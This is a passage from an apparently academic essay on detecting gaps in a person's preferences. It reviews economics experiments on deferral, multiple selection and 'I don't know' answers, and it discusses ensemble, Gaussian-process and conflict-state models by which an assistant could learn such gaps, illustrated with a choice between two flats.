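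The two principals choose differently when all three flats are available. The compromise isn't the best of the three at any weight, so the principal with a varying weight never picks it. The principal with independent errors picks it about 16% of the time.

If the principal never picks the compromise, that is evidence that their choices come from a varying weight rather than a separate error for each flat. It doesn't establish a gap, because the principal's ranking might be complete at every moment but change with their mood. Picking the compromise doesn't rule out a gap either, since some people with gaps may pick arbitrarily among all the options that no other option clearly beats.

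Other apparent gaps disappear when a question covers several choices at once. Suppose a parent has one ticket to each of two concerts and wants each of their two children to go to one. The parent can't say who should get the first ticket without knowing who gets the second. Flanigan and Si prove that perfectly balanced priorities of this kind cannot be detected from isolated comparisons. If the parent also leans very slightly towards the older child, an assistant that asks about each ticket separately would learn only that preference and give the older child both tickets. Asking about the two tickets together would avoid the mistake.

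### Letting the principal decline

An assistant could also let its principal decline to choose, but declining wouldn't by itself prove that the principal finds the options incomparable. *Indecision Modeling* (2020) includes an "indecisive" answer while assuming that each person has an underlying utility for every item. Benavoli and colleagues describe someone with a single utility who declines whenever two options are too close to tell apart, and they distinguish this from real incomparability.

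Combining this with graded improvements gives a better test. Suppose a principal with one utility declines to choose whenever the difference is 0.2 or less. If the beautiful flat improves by 0.1, they will decline to choose between it and the cheap one, and they will also decline when one of two identical flats improves by 0.1. A principal with two utilities will immediately choose the improved flat from the identical pair, but will decline the conflicting pair until the beautiful flat has improved by more than 1. The test distinguishes the two principals as long as the first one's threshold is the same for every pair. If that threshold rises to 1 for difficult comparisons, both principals will decline in the same cases.

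The assistant could then compare when the principal declines with what they pick when they have to choose. Suppose they decline after an improvement of 0.4, but pick the improved flat 98% of the time in forced choices. Someone who detects the difference that reliably probably isn't declining because the flats seem too similar. A gap would explain both results, although a cautious person might also decline to avoid even a 2% chance of a mistake.

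Another possibility is to let people choose both options. *Eliciting and Distinguishing Between Weak and Incomplete Preferences* (2021) uses incentivized choices of several options at once to separate strict preference from indifference. Adding a small-improvement test could also reveal a gap in the principal's preferences, since a principal who still chooses both flats after one is noticeably improved wasn't simply indifferent.

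The assistant might instead offer "incomparable" as a separate answer. Wang doubts that this would work for large surveys, because most people don't know the concept and can't reliably distinguish it from indifference or uncertainty. Relying on a few experts who understand the distinction would make the results unrepresentative. This objection is weaker for an assistant with a single principal, because it could explain the difference and check the answers by slightly improving one option.

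Reports of indecision can be useful even if they don't reveal its cause. Flanigan and Si simulated people choosing between candidates with five features, and tried to learn how much weight each person gave each feature. In one set of simulations, undecided people had to answer anyway, so they flipped a coin, followed their most important priority, or picked the candidate most like themselves. A learner that assumed the Bradley-Terry model estimated the weights with errors of 14% to 24% of the maximum possible. On average, its choices lost at most 2.6% of the possible value, but in the worst cases they lost 17% to 39%.

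In another set of simulations, learners that could use reports of indecision usually learned faster than one using forced choices, even when the forced choices fitted Bradley-Terry perfectly, but not when indecision was very common. Whether people distinguished conflict from indifference made almost no difference. The learners that used these reports also did about as well with a flexible noise model as with the correct one, while forced-choice learners did worse with the flexible model. Reports of indecision may therefore make a learner less dependent on assumptions about noise. However, the simulated people followed a reporting rule whose form the learner already knew, and real people may decline to choose for other reasons.

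### Paying to postpone

None of these methods directly tests whether a principal has a preference they could still discover, but an offer to postpone the decision comes closer. Suppose the principal thinks one of two flats would suit them better, by an amount worth €60 a month, but that it's equally likely to be either. If they choose now, they have a 50% chance of getting the worse flat. A trial week in each that would show them which is better is therefore worth €30 a month on average, and they should be willing to pay up to that much for it. A principal has no reason to pay if they are indifferent and expect to stay so, or if they have a gap in their preferences and expect the trial to change nothing.

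However, people may also postpone a decision because they find it unpleasant. Flanigan and Si cite work by Amos Tversky and Eldar Shafir in which difficult trade-offs led people to put off choosing. The assistant could therefore offer two delays of the same length, one with a trial week in each flat and one with no new information. A principal who pays only for the delay with the trials probably expects to learn something from them, while one who pays equally for both may just want to avoid the choice. But expecting to learn from the trials doesn't mean that a preference already exists, since the trials might create one instead of revealing it.

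## What do experiments find when people may decline to choose?

Economists have run several experiments that let people decline to choose. Depending on the design, people can pay to decide later, pick several options at once, answer that they don't know, or leave the choice to chance. Most of these experiments use real rewards, so a careless or dishonest answer can leave people with a worse reward.

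Asking people directly tests one of the five explanations for the two flats, that the principal has a preference and would report it. It is harder to tell a preference gap from exact indifference, carelessness, or a preference the person hasn't yet discovered.

### Paying to postpone

Suppose the landlords of both flats offer €10 a month off to anyone who signs today. A principal who knows which flat they prefer should take the discount on it. An indifferent principal should take either discount, because a discounted flat is better than either flat at full rent. A principal who would rather wait a week and pay full rent is neither indifferent nor sure which flat they prefer.

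Eric Danan and Anthony Ziegelmeyer's 2006 working paper, *Are preferences complete?*, used this idea. *Choice, deferral, and consistency* (Costa-Gomes, Cueva and colleagues, 2022) describes the design. People compared a lottery with a sum of cash. They could commit to the lottery with slightly higher prizes, commit to slightly more cash, or keep the two original options open. A week later, the experimenters drew one decision at random and carried it out, and anyone who had kept the options open chose then. Some people postponed even though this meant giving up the improvement, which Danan and Ziegelmeyer took as a sign of true indecisiveness.

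Cettolin and Riedl (2015), in *Revealed Incomplete Preferences under Uncertainty*, object that this conclusion assumes a link between incomplete preferences and a wish for flexibility. The method rules out exact indifference, but people may also wait because they expect to discover a preference they already have. People whose preferences will stay incomplete have no reason to wait.

Costa-Gomes and colleagues used real goods and changed what people could learn by waiting. They showed people at the University of St Andrews menus of two to five headsets with similar prices but different strengths. One group had to choose from every menu, while the other could also answer "I'm not choosing now". At the end, the researchers drew one menu for each person and asked for a final choice from it. One person in four received the headset they chose. Winners lost a little cash if they had put off choosing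 from that menu, and more if they changed their minds.

In the first experiment, with 161 people, postponing cost £1 and people could try out the headsets before the final choice. In the second, with 121 people, postponing cost 50p and brought no new information. People postponed on 3.8 menus on average in the first experiment and 4.8 in the second, and the difference wasn't statistically significant. This is some evidence that they weren't mainly waiting for the trial, since people with that motive should postpone more often in the first experiment. However, the lower price in the second may have made up for the lack of a trial. People may also have hoped to learn their own taste just by thinking for longer.

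Postponing a choice cost very little in both experiments. In the second, a person who postponed lost the 50p only if they won a headset and the researchers had drawn that menu out of 26, so each postponement cost about half a penny on average. An indifferent person might well pay that to avoid the bother of choosing. Carelessness was also a problem. In the first experiment, 58 people postponed on at least one menu that contained a single headset, where waiting could only lose them money. The researchers excluded them, which left 86 people in the group that could decline, but they report that their main results hold without this exclusion.

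About a third of the people who could decline did so at least once. Over both experiments, 71% of those who could decline never contradicted themselves in the choices they made, compared with 57% of those who had to choose. Part of this difference arises because people who make fewer choices have fewer chances to contradict themselves. After the researchers subtracted the rate at which random choosers would have avoided contradictions, the figures were 61% and 57%.

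Answers to a personality questionnaire are better evidence that carelessness doesn't explain all inconsistent choices. Among people who had to choose, 70% of the most decisive third were fully consistent, but only 47% of the most indecisive third were. Among people who could decline, the indecisive (78%) were just as consistent as the decisive (72%). If indecisive people were merely inattentive, the option to decline would probably not have helped them so much.

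### Picking more than one option

In *Eliciting and Distinguishing Between Weak and Incomplete Preferences*, the economist Georgios Gerasimou showed 273 people 50 menus, each with two to four pairs of £10 gift cards, and let them tick more than one pair per menu. Everyone started with £2.40 and received a pair from one randomly drawn menu. Those who had ticked every pair on that menu got one at random and kept the full £2.40. Those who had ticked only some made a final choice, and kept the full sum if they chose a pair they had ticked, but only £1.20 if they didn't. About half the people could also decline to choose from a menu, which cost them 30p if that menu was drawn.

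An indifferent person can tick both of two pairs for free and has no reason to pay for a delay. But ticking both doesn't prove indifference, since someone with a gap might also tick both and let chance decide. Gerasimou therefore looked for patterns across all 50 menus, and compared each person's answers with three rules:

- A person with a complete ranking ticks every option that ties for best.
- A person with gaps ticks every option that no other option beats.
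- A person with gaps ticks whatever is at least as good as everything else on the menu, and declines if nothing is.

People who follow the last rule reveal both ties and gaps. When two pairs of cards are both available, they always tick both or neither if they are indifferent between them, and never tick either if they have a gap. Ticking every unbeaten option reveals less, because the same answers would also fit someone who has gaps and no ties.

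Of the 135 people who could decline to choose, 74 came within about five decisions of following one of the rules perfectly. Of these, 30 best fitted the complete ranking, 7 best fitted ticking unbeaten options, and 37 best fitted declining when nothing was best. In that last group, 30 people had ties as well as gaps, so the method can separate the two within one person's answers. Random clicking is an unlikely explanation for the 74 people's answers, since none of 10,000 simulated random clickers came within 19 decisions of any rule.

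The gaps may not have lasted. When Gerasimou analysed the first and last 25 decisions separately, the same rule fitted best throughout for only 15 of the 74 people. Another 17 moved from a rule with gaps to a complete ranking, and 8 moved the other way. Some of this is bound to be noise, because 25 decisions is a small sample. But the people who moved to a complete ranking had received no new information about the gift cards. They may have discovered a preference they already had or formed one as they went along, and their answers fit both explanations.

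### Answering "I don't know"

Nielsen and Rigotti (2022), in *Revealed Incomplete Preferences*, asked 639 people online to compare gambles on whether a dictionary's word of the day would be a verb. One gamble paid $2 for a verb and $14 for anything else, while another paid $11 for a verb and $9 for anything else. People could rank either gamble higher, rank them exactly the same, or answer "I don't know how I rank Gambles 1 and 2".

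The researchers told people that an algorithm would learn their tastes from how they ranked gambles, then choose a gamble for them. It would ignore any question they answered with "I don't know". People therefore had a reason to rank the gambles when they could, and to say "I don't know" when a ranking might mislead the algorithm. Halevy, Walker-Jones and Zrill (2025), in *Difficult Decisions*, object that this doesn't guarantee honest answers, and that people who would most like a random choice have no way to teach the algorithm to make one.

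39% of people answered "I don't know" at least once, but they did so in only about 3% of comparisons. They seem to have understood how this answer differs from indifference. When the two gambles were identical, 93% ranked them the same and fewer than 1% said they didn't know. People also tended to report ties between gambles with similar payments, and to say they didn't know when the payments were further apart.

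Uncertainty about the odds explains little of this. Among people who were sure of their estimate of the chance of a verb, 36% said "I don't know" at least once, compared with 43% of those who were unsure. When the researchers told new groups the exact odds, 37% did so. Nielsen and Rigotti conclude that the gaps in people's preferences come mainly from their tastes, in this case how much risk they are willing to take.

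The answer "I don't know how I rank" fits a person with an undiscovered ranking at least as well as a person with none, so it doesn't show that people lacked a preference. Of those who had used the answer, 75% later explained that they didn't know which gamble they preferred. In a further test with 200 people, the researchers hid some of the payments or wrote them as complicated formulas, and 76% said "I don't know" at least once. Many of them presumably lacked information, or the patience to do the arithmetic.

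The original 639 people also answered every question without the extra options, and reversed 14% of the strict preferences they had reported. Nielsen and Rigotti suggest that such reversals reveal incompleteness that people aren't aware of. If every reversal counts as incompleteness, 98% of the participants have incomplete preferences.

The 98% figure is weak evidence of how common gaps are. Each person reported about 45 strict preferences, so someone with a complete ranking who reversed one answer in twenty by accident would have a 90% chance of at least one reversal. People did make mistakes, and when one gamble paid more whatever the word was, they failed to rank it higher 11% of the time.

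Comparing questions is more informative. The questions that produced the most reversals were also those where other people most often said they didn't know, with correlations of 0.83 and 0.80 for the two sets of questions. Simple inattention doesn't explain this well, because it should affect all questions about equally. But the same pattern could appear if people have a complete ranking and make more mistakes on harder comparisons.

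### Leaving it to chance

Cettolin and Riedl's experiment is close to a small-improvement test repeated 21 times. People could win €15 by drawing a ball of their chosen colour from one of two urns. Urn B held 100 red and black balls in an unknown mix. Urn A's mix was known and went from 100 red balls to none in steps of five. For each mix, people could pick an urn or say they were indifferent, in which case a fair random device picked for them.

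Someone who thinks Urn B has exactly a 40% chance of winning is indifferent only when Urn A holds 40 balls of their colour, so they should choose the middle answer, "I am indifferent", at most once. If their probability for Urn B is instead the whole range from 30% to 50%, they can't rank the urns when Urn A holds 35, 40 or 45 balls of their colour, and may choose the middle answer three times. About half the people chose it more than once, which is evidence that they did not see the urns as exactly tied, despite the answer's wording.

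When the researchers replaced Urn B with a sure payment, hardly anyone used the middle answer more than once. This makes it unlikely that people were careless or thought five balls too few to matter. But some people may like leaving things to chance. Costa-Gomes and colleagues report a follow-up in which Cettolin and Riedl offered the random device for a small fee. Of the people who had used it repeatedly, half were never willing to pay and about a third always were. Only those who never paid are good candidates for a gap. If the same proportions held in the original experiment, they would make up about a quarter of everyone tested.

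Halevy and colleagues identify answers that no plausible complete preference could produce. In each of 12 rounds, 218 students in Toronto saw two shapes and could win 30 Canadian dollars by betting on the larger one. They could bet on either shape or mix the two bets in any proportion. They also compared each bet with lottery tickets that offered the same prize with a known chance of winning. For each bet, they could mark a range of tickets for which they wanted a coin toss to decide between the ticket and the bet.

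Suppose someone marks the range from 45% to 55% for both shapes.

1. Consider a ticket with a 54% chance of winning. The person accepts a coin toss between this ticket and the left shape, and also one between this ticket and the right shape. If their preferences are complete, they must like each coin toss at least as much as the ticket itself.
2. Assume that if they like two things at least as much as the ticket, they also like any mixture of the two at least as much. Economists call such preferences convex, and use them to explain why people hedge their bets.
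3. Mix the two coin tosses equally. Half the time the person gets the ticket. The other half they bet on a random shape, which gives them a 50% chance of winning whichever shape is larger.
4. The mixture therefore wins 52% of the time. It follows that the person likes a 52% chance of the prize at least as much as a 54% chance, which is absurd.

So no complete and convex preference fits these answers. A person who can't rank the ticket against either bet could still answer this way, because accepting the coin toss wouldn't mean they liked it at least as much as the ticket.

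The students mixed their bets in 63% of rounds. Their answers fitted exact indifference in 32% of those rounds and hedging in another 38%. In the remaining 30%, no complete and convex preference fitted their answers. Halevy and colleagues treat this 30% as a lower bound on how often preferences were incomplete, since someone with incomplete preferences may give answers that a complete preference also fits. Among students who got three easy check rounds right, the figure is still 26% with those rounds excluded, so carelessness probably explains little of it.

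One comparison shows that gaps don't come only from difficulty. The students saw a pair of squares and a pair of rectangles with almost the same areas, and were about equally good at picking the larger shape (58% for squares and 55% for rectangles). With the squares, half the students gave each shape exactly a 50% chance, which suggests indifference, and 32% marked at least one range. With the rectangles, only 18% gave each shape exactly 50%, and 54% marked at least one range. To compare squares you only need to look at one side of each, but rectangles differ in both length and width.

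In both experiments, everyone wants to win the prize, so any gaps are in people's beliefs, not their tastes. Measuring with a ruler or counting the balls would fill those gaps.

### Choosing between patients

In *Indecision Modeling*, McElfresh and colleagues studied why people are indecisive about moral choices. In an online survey, people decided which of two hypothetical patients should receive a kidney. One group could also choose to flip a coin, while the other had to pick a patient.

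The researchers compared several models of when a person declines to choose between two patients. In the most familiar model, the person declines when the patients seem almost equally deserving. In others, indecision depends on how strong each patient's claim is on its own, or on a conflict between features that favour different patients. Near-equality didn't explain all of the indecision, so an assistant that treats every "I can't decide" as a near-tie would misread some of its principal's answers.

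However, the models still assign each patient an underlying value, so a good fit doesn't establish that the person has no ranking. Some people may also flip a coin because it seems fair to give both patients a chance, even if they think one has a slightly better claim. This explanation is much less likely when people choose between flats, because they don't need to be fair to the flats.

### Gaps and undiscovered preferences

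Experiments can distinguish incomparability from exact indifference by improving one option or by using a graded series of comparisons. They can also do this by letting people select several options or decline to choose, if people follow a suitable rule when they respond. But none of these experiments distinguishes incomparability from a preference the person hasn't discovered. In both cases, people may postpone, decline or say they don't know, and may answer differently later.

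The experiments with urns and shapes have a similar problem, since someone might have an exact probability without knowing it.

Preferences can also become clearer during an experiment. Among people who had to choose a headset from every menu, the odds of an inconsistent choice fell by about 5% with each new menu, though they learned nothing new about the headsets. Costa-Gomes and colleagues call this introspective learning. People may have discovered a preference they had from the start, as the term implies, or they may equally have settled on a rule, such as always taking the wireless headset, and stuck to it. Nielsen and Rigotti acknowledge that they couldn't detect whether people in their own experiment had completed their preferences in this way.

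Researchers could test whether trying options creates preferences or reveals them by letting people try the same options in a random order. If the order affected which option people later chose consistently, the trials would have created some of those preferences. This result would describe the group, though, so an assistant still couldn't be sure whether its own principal's preference had been created or revealed.

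### From small gambles to flats

The share of people who show signs of a gap depends heavily on the task. Nielsen and Rigotti cite one series of studies in which about 10% of people were indecisive and another in which 87% were unsure at least once. Neither figure would be a good estimate of the chance that a principal choosing a flat has a gap.

People declined to rank gambles in about 3% of comparisons, but declined to choose in 12% of comparisons between two pairs of gift cards and on about a sixth of the headset menus. The methods differ too much for an exact comparison, but simple sums of money are plausibly unusually easy to rank. Nielsen and Rigotti likewise regard their results as a lower bound.

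Two patterns seem more likely to apply to flats than the percentages do. People report more gaps between options that are far apart, and the shapes experiment suggests that having more features to weigh also matters. Flats differ in many ways, but a flat also matters far more than a $14 gamble, and someone who spends weeks choosing one may form a preference they would never bother to form about gambles.

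The answer can also depend on how one asks. Cailloux and Destercke describe work by Amos Tversky and others on choices involving two criteria, such as between two programmes to deal with a polluted beach. In one method, people choose directly. In another, they fill in a missing figure with the value that would make the options equally good, which also implies a ranking. The two methods give systematically different results. An assistant that asks "Which flat do you prefer?" could therefore end up with a different ranking from one that asks "At what rent would the flats be equally good?", and neither would see any sign of a gap.

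## Can a learning system be built that represents both?

Most systems that pursue several goals at once look for the best option. If the principal has a preference gap, there may be no best option, and standard methods cannot record this.

### Why optimisers miss gaps

A typical self-driving car scores each candidate path on safety, comfort, progress, position in the lane and energy use, then picks the path with the best weighted sum. Engineers choose the weights by running test scenarios. Wang points out that nobody claims these weights express a defensible view of how to distribute risk on the road.

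Wang argues that such a system can't identify incomparable options. A weighted sum gives each option a single number, so the system assumes completeness before it has seen any options. With a weight of 0.53 on beauty, an assistant will rank the beautiful flat A (10, 0) above the cheap flat B (0, 10) by 5.3 points to 4.7, whether or not its principal prefers A.

The other standard method, Pareto optimisation, uses no weights. It removes an option only if another is at least as good on every goal and better on at least one. The remaining options form the Pareto front. Wang describes how Dimitris Bertsimas and colleagues simulated hundreds of policies for distributing donated livers in the United States. They plotted how the policies traded off deaths, transport distance and regional differences in access, and left policymakers to choose among those on the front.

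A Pareto front can look like a list of incomparable options, but a pair of flats on it could be any of the following:

- **A gap.** If every weight from 0.4 to 0.6 is permissible for the principal, A and B are incomparable.
- **A tie.** If the principal's weight is exactly 0.5, they are indifferent between A and B.
- **A clear preference.** A flat that scores (0, 0.1) is on the front with A because it is slightly cheaper, but A is at least 3.9 points better at every weight from 0.4 to 0.6.

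Wang's own example of a clear preference is a choice between preventing the Holocaust and having a piece of cake. Each option does better on one goal, but nobody would find the choice hard. The front also depends only on how the flats score for beauty and cheapness, so it is the same for every principal.

Wang concludes that no AI agent designed as an optimiser can identify hard choices. The argument works against both of these methods, but the conclusion is too broad, because a system can optimise one thing and represent another. An assistant could search for the model that best explains its principal's answers, and that model might include gaps in the principal's preferences. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* draws a similar distinction between how a system learns and what it learns. A system can use ordinary, exact probabilities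 to learn incomplete preferences.

### An ensemble that has to agree

Wang suggests a remedy but doesn't test it. An agent would contain several reward models with slightly different weights, and would rank one option above another only if all the models agreed. Ensembles usually combine their members' answers by voting or averaging, but this one would treat disagreement as the sign of a hard choice. Each model corresponds to one of the "jurors" that Hájek and Rabinowicz imagine in a person's head.

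For the flats, two members with weights of 0.4 and 0.6 are enough to reproduce the results from the full range. They rank A and B differently, even after a one-point improvement to A, but both rank A higher after a three-point improvement. The ensemble therefore responds to small improvements as Wang intends.

Indifference is harder to represent. In Wang's design, all the members rank two identical options as equal. But when there are two goals, members with different weights can't both rank two flats as equal unless the flats match on both beauty and cheapness. The members could represent a principal who is exactly indifferent between A and B only if they all had the same weight.

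Wang says the weights should reflect the range of permissible trade-offs. Designers who knew this range could set the weights by hand, but an assistant would have to learn them, and the usual methods of training an ensemble could fail in two ways.

When data are scarce, the members disagree too much. Suppose the principal has an exact weight of 0.53, but their answers so far show only that it lies between 0.4 and 0.6. The trained members could have weights anywhere in that range, and would disagree about A and B. The agent would then report a hard choice, even though one more question would have revealed the preference. Banerjee and colleagues saw similar variation when they trained ten reward models on the same data.

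With plentiful data, the ensemble's members can converge on one weight even when the principal's preferences permit a range. Suppose every weight from 0.4 to 0.6 is permissible, and the principal makes forced choices with a weight that varies around 0.5. Each member is fitted with the single weight that best matches all these choices, so all the members end up close to 0.5. The ensemble then treats A and B as nearly tied, and after a one-point improvement to A, every member ranks A above B, even though the principal still finds them incomparable.

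Wang distinguishes the ensemble from robust optimisation, which assumes that one weight in a range is correct and looks for a choice that does well across the range. In the ensemble, no single weight is correct, even when nothing is uncertain. The ensemble won't learn this difference in what the weights mean unless the training method reflects it.

Label ranking with abstention has a similar problem. In label ranking, a system predicts how someone would order a set of items, such as five flats. A version that can abstain estimates the probability that the person prefers one flat to another, and ranks the pair only if this is above, say, 80%. Researchers often call the remaining pairs "incomparable", but the system may just be unsure which flat the person prefers.

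If the principal's weight is equally likely to be anywhere from 0.4 to 0.6, the probability that they prefer A to B is 50%, so the system abstains. Once further answers narrow the range to 0.524–0.545, it ranks A first. It may also rank pairs that are incomparable. A principal with two conflicting utilities can pick an improved flat in 98% of forced choices and still have a gap, and a system trained on those choices would rank that flat first. Abstaining is a sensible way to avoid guessing, but it reflects only what the system knows, so we can't infer from an unranked pair that the principal finds the two options incomparable.

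### Learning several utilities at once

In a better design, the system also learns the gap. One way is to use Gaussian processes, which are probability distributions over functions. A Gaussian process can give every flat an estimated utility and a margin of error, which is usually smaller for flats similar to those the principal has already compared.

*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* demonstrates the method on a simulated person with two hidden utilities. The options are numbers between 1 and 9 that stand for actions, and the person may keep one option or both. Offered 2.8 and 6.8, the person keeps only 6.8 because it is higher on both utilities (9.47 and 3.05, compared with 7.25 and 1.79). Offered 5.2 and 6.8, the person keeps both because 5.2 is slightly worse on the first utility (9.1) but much better on the second (8.88).

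The learner observes only which options the person keeps. From 100 choices among 60 options, it recovered both utilities, except for their scale. It can't learn the scale, because stretching a utility without reordering the options doesn't change the choices.

Benavoli, Azzimonti and Piga (2023), in *Learning Choice Functions with Gaussian Processes*, give the formula that links utilities to choices. Let d₁ and d₂ be A's leads over B on the two utilities, and let σ be the amount of noise. Then

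P(keeps only A) = Φ(d₁/σ) × Φ(d₂/σ),

P(keeps only B) = Φ(−d₁/σ) × Φ(−d₂/σ),

and otherwise the person keeps both. With σ = 0.5, someone for whom A leads by 1 on both utilities keeps only A about 96% of the time. If A leads by 1 on one utility and trails by 1 on the other, they keep both flats about 96% of the time.

The system now represents uncertainty and incomparability separately. The margins of error show what it hasn't learned, and a gap exists wherever the two utilities rank two flats in opposite orders. Suppose we draw 1,000 possible pairs of utilities from what the system has learned, and count how each pair ranks the flats. The table shows three results we might get.

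| What the system has learned | A ahead on both | B ahead on both | Utilities conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| There is probably a preference, but it could be for either flat | 480 | 470 | 50 |
| There is almost certainly a gap | 20 | 30 | 950 |
| There is either a preference for A or a gap | 500 | 10 | 490 |

An ensemble under a unanimity rule would leave the flats unranked in all three cases. Here the assistant can tell the cases apart because it has a probability for each possible state of the principal, as in the two-level representation.

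The system can test for gaps in the principal's preferences instead of assuming they exist. Benavoli and colleagues also learn the number of utilities, by checking how well models with different numbers of utilities predict choices left out of the training data. If a model with one utility predicts best, the principal's choices give no evidence of a gap.

*A tutorial on learning from preferences and choices with Gaussian Processes* (2024) applies the method to 160 choices that a real student made among 50 images of ellipses. On choices it hadn't seen, the model predicted with 84% accuracy whether the student kept or rejected an ellipse. It also learned that some ellipses were incomparable, with each scoring higher on a different utility.

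However, the learned utilities have no labels. One might reflect how round an ellipse is and the other how it is tilted, but the model provides no way to confirm this. An assistant could similarly detect that two of its principal's concerns conflict without being able to identify them as beauty and money. The data also come from a single student, who may not have followed the rule that the model assumes.

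Benavoli and colleagues' method assumes that no two options are exactly equal, so if a principal keeps both flats out of indifference, the system wrongly counts this as evidence that the flats are incomparable.

People may also keep two options because the options are too close in value to tell apart. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* models this case separately, with a person who has a single utility function and keeps both options unless the utility of one exceeds the other's by more than a fixed threshold.

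An assistant can test this explanation without knowing the limit. Suppose the principal sees the beautiful flat at three different rents. They choose the lowest rent over the middle one, and the middle one over the highest, but they keep both flats whenever they compare any of these versions with the plain flat. If they had one utility and a fixed limit, the utilities of the lowest-rent and highest-rent versions would have to differ by more than twice the limit. But the plain flat would have to be within the limit of both, so they could differ by at most twice the limit, which is a contradiction. Two conflicting utilities would explain the choices, and so would a limit that grows when flats are harder to compare.

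The most serious problem is that the principal may not know what they want. In an example from Benavoli and colleagues, a laptop buyer may keep two laptops under consideration because one is faster and the other is lighter, or because she doesn't know whether she'll use the laptop for simulations or for office work. They model both cases with several utilities, so although their method separates the assistant's ignorance from a gap in the principal's preferences, it doesn't separate the principal's own ignorance from such a gap.

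### Conflict and indifference as separate states

The July 2026 model by Flanigan and Si has a separate state for indifference. A person can prefer A, prefer B, be indifferent, or be in conflict. Each of their priorities has a weight, and the weights add up to 1. When each choice can be judged separately, the model works as follows:

1. For every priority that favours A, multiply A's lead by the priority's weight. The sum is the support for A, s⁺. The support for B, s⁻, is calculated in the same way.
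2. The total support is r = s⁺ + s⁻, and the difference is κ = s⁺ − s⁻.
3. If r is below a threshold τᵣ, the person is indifferent.
4. Otherwise, they prefer A if κ is at least τₖ × r, and prefer B if −κ is at least τₖ × r. If neither condition holds, they are in conflict.

For the flats, let beauty and cheapness each have a weight of 0.5, and set τᵣ to 1.5 points and τₖ to 0.2. (Flanigan and Si use a smaller scale, on which no lead is greater than 1.)

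| Comparison | Support for the first flat | Support for the second | Total | Difference | State |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (10, 0) or B (0, 10) | 5 | 5 | 10 | 0 | conflict |
| A improved by 1 point, or B | 5.5 | 4.5 | 10 | 1 | conflict |
| A improved by 3 points, or B | 6.5 | 3.5 | 10 | 3 | prefers A |
| A, or the similar flat (9, 1) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0 | indifferent |
| A improved by 1 point, or the original A | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | indifferent |

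The last row shows that "indifferent" doesn't mean an exact tie in this model. The improved flat is better in both respects, but too little is at stake for the person to prefer it. This makes the small-improvement test harder to use. The improvement must be at least 1.5 points for the person to prefer the improved A to the original, but less than 2 points, because a larger one ends the conflict with B. If τᵣ were 2 points, no improvement would reveal the gap.

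The first three rows match what the unanimity rule gives for weights from 0.4 to 0.6, because the condition for preferring A, s⁺ − s⁻ ≥ 0.2 × (s⁺ + s⁻), can be rewritten as 0.8 × s⁺ ≥ 1.2 × s⁻. This means A must still win if every priority that favours it counts for 20% less and every priority that favours B counts for 20% more. Flanigan and Si's learner estimates only one weight for each priority, but together with τₖ these estimates imply a range of weights.

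The range has the same relative width for every priority, which won't suit every principal. Suppose one flat costs €100 a month less in rent than another but €90 more in heating. If rent and heating are separate priorities with equal weights, the supports are 50 and 45, which the model classifies as a conflict. Most principals would take the flat that saves them €10 a month. The designer could avoid this by treating all costs as one priority, but would have to know in advance which priorities the principal can trade off exactly.

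To see whether people experience such conflicts, Flanigan and Si examined transcripts from an earlier study, in which 20 people talked through three choices about who should receive a kidney. They looked for signs of indecision, such as going back and forth, hedging, self-correction and discomfort with choosing. Eighteen participants showed at least one sign, and eight showed signs on at least two choices. One participant had to choose between a patient who would live 10 more years and had a dependent, and one who would live 20 more years and had none. The participant said they "wouldn't sleep well after making this decision".

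These counts are good evidence that forced choices hide indecision, but weaker evidence that preferences have gaps. Someone who hedges may have no preference, or may have one and still be working out what it is.

In Flanigan and Si's simulations, each decision had five candidates, and each test used 40 randomly drawn sets of weights. The learner asked 100 questions, each comparing two candidates. For each question, it drew 50 random pairs and chose the one whose answer it estimated would reveal the most about the weights.

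The simulations compared learners that received different answers. One used reports of conflict and indifference, and another used forced choices that fitted its Bradley-Terry model perfectly. A third discarded every question on which the person was undecided, which Drago and colleagues say is what practical systems do. The error in the table is the total difference between the true and estimated weights, which can be at most 2. The value lost is the average loss from choosing with the estimated weights, as a share of what was at stake.

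| Learner | Error after 100 questions, both thresholds 0.4 | Value lost after 25 questions, both thresholds 0.4 | Value lost after 25 questions, both thresholds 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uses reports of indecision | 0.014 | 0.03% | 0.03% |
| Uses forced choices | 0.16 | 1.2% | 0.8% |
| Discards undecided answers | 0.34 | 1.8% | 5.4% |

Discarding undecided answers did worst because those answers aren't missing at random. They come from questions where the person's priorities are most evenly balanced or where little is at stake.

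The flats example shows why a report of conflict can be so informative. Suppose the assistant knows that τₖ is 0.2 but doesn't know the weight on beauty. If the principal prefers A to B, the weight is between 0.6 and 1. If they report a conflict, it is between 0.4 and 0.6.

A learner that had to estimate both the thresholds and the weights was almost as fast as one that already knew the thresholds. That is encouraging, because a real assistant wouldn't know its principal's thresholds in advance. But the learner chose its own questions, and Flanigan and Si note that the benefit could be much smaller with random questions.

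Like the Gaussian-process method, this model separates what the learner doesn't know from the state the person is in. It also has no state for a person who has a preference but hasn't discovered it, so if such a person reported a conflict, the learner would record a conflict.

### Shrinking ignorance to an interval

With either kind of model, more data should reduce the assistant's uncertainty, but only as far as the principal's preferences allow. The table shows how two principals would answer questions comparing the beautiful flat (10, 0) with a series of progressively cheaper flats. One principal has an exact weight of 0.53, while the other's preferences permit every weight from 0.4 to 0.6. Both know their own preferences and can report having no preference between two flats.

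| Cheaper flat | Weight at which the two flats tie | Answer with an exact weight of 0.53 | Answer if 0.4 to 0.6 is permissible |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 6.5) | 0.394 | beautiful | beautiful |
| (0, 7) | 0.412 | beautiful | no preference |
| (0, 10) | 0.5 | beautiful | no preference |
| (0, 11) | 0.524 | beautiful | no preference |
| (0, 12) | 0.545 | cheaper | no preference |
| (0, 14) | 0.583 | cheaper | no preference |
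| (0, 16) | 0.615 | cheaper | cheaper |

As before, the first principal's answers narrow the weight to between 0.524 and 0.545. The second principal's answers show that the lowest permissible weight is between 0.394 and 0.412, and the highest between 0.583 and 0.615. More questions would reduce the assistant's ignorance of where the two ends are, but the distance between them, which is the gap, would stay close to 0.2.

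Two answers of "no preference" rule out an exact tie, because a tie could occur at only one point in the series. But the assistant can never confirm that a weight is exact. The first principal might have a gap from 0.53 to 0.535, which these questions are too coarse to detect, though such a narrow gap wouldn't matter for most decisions about flats.

If a principal had an exact weight but didn't know it, the interval might instead describe the limits of their self-knowledge.

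### Can a language model label hard choices?

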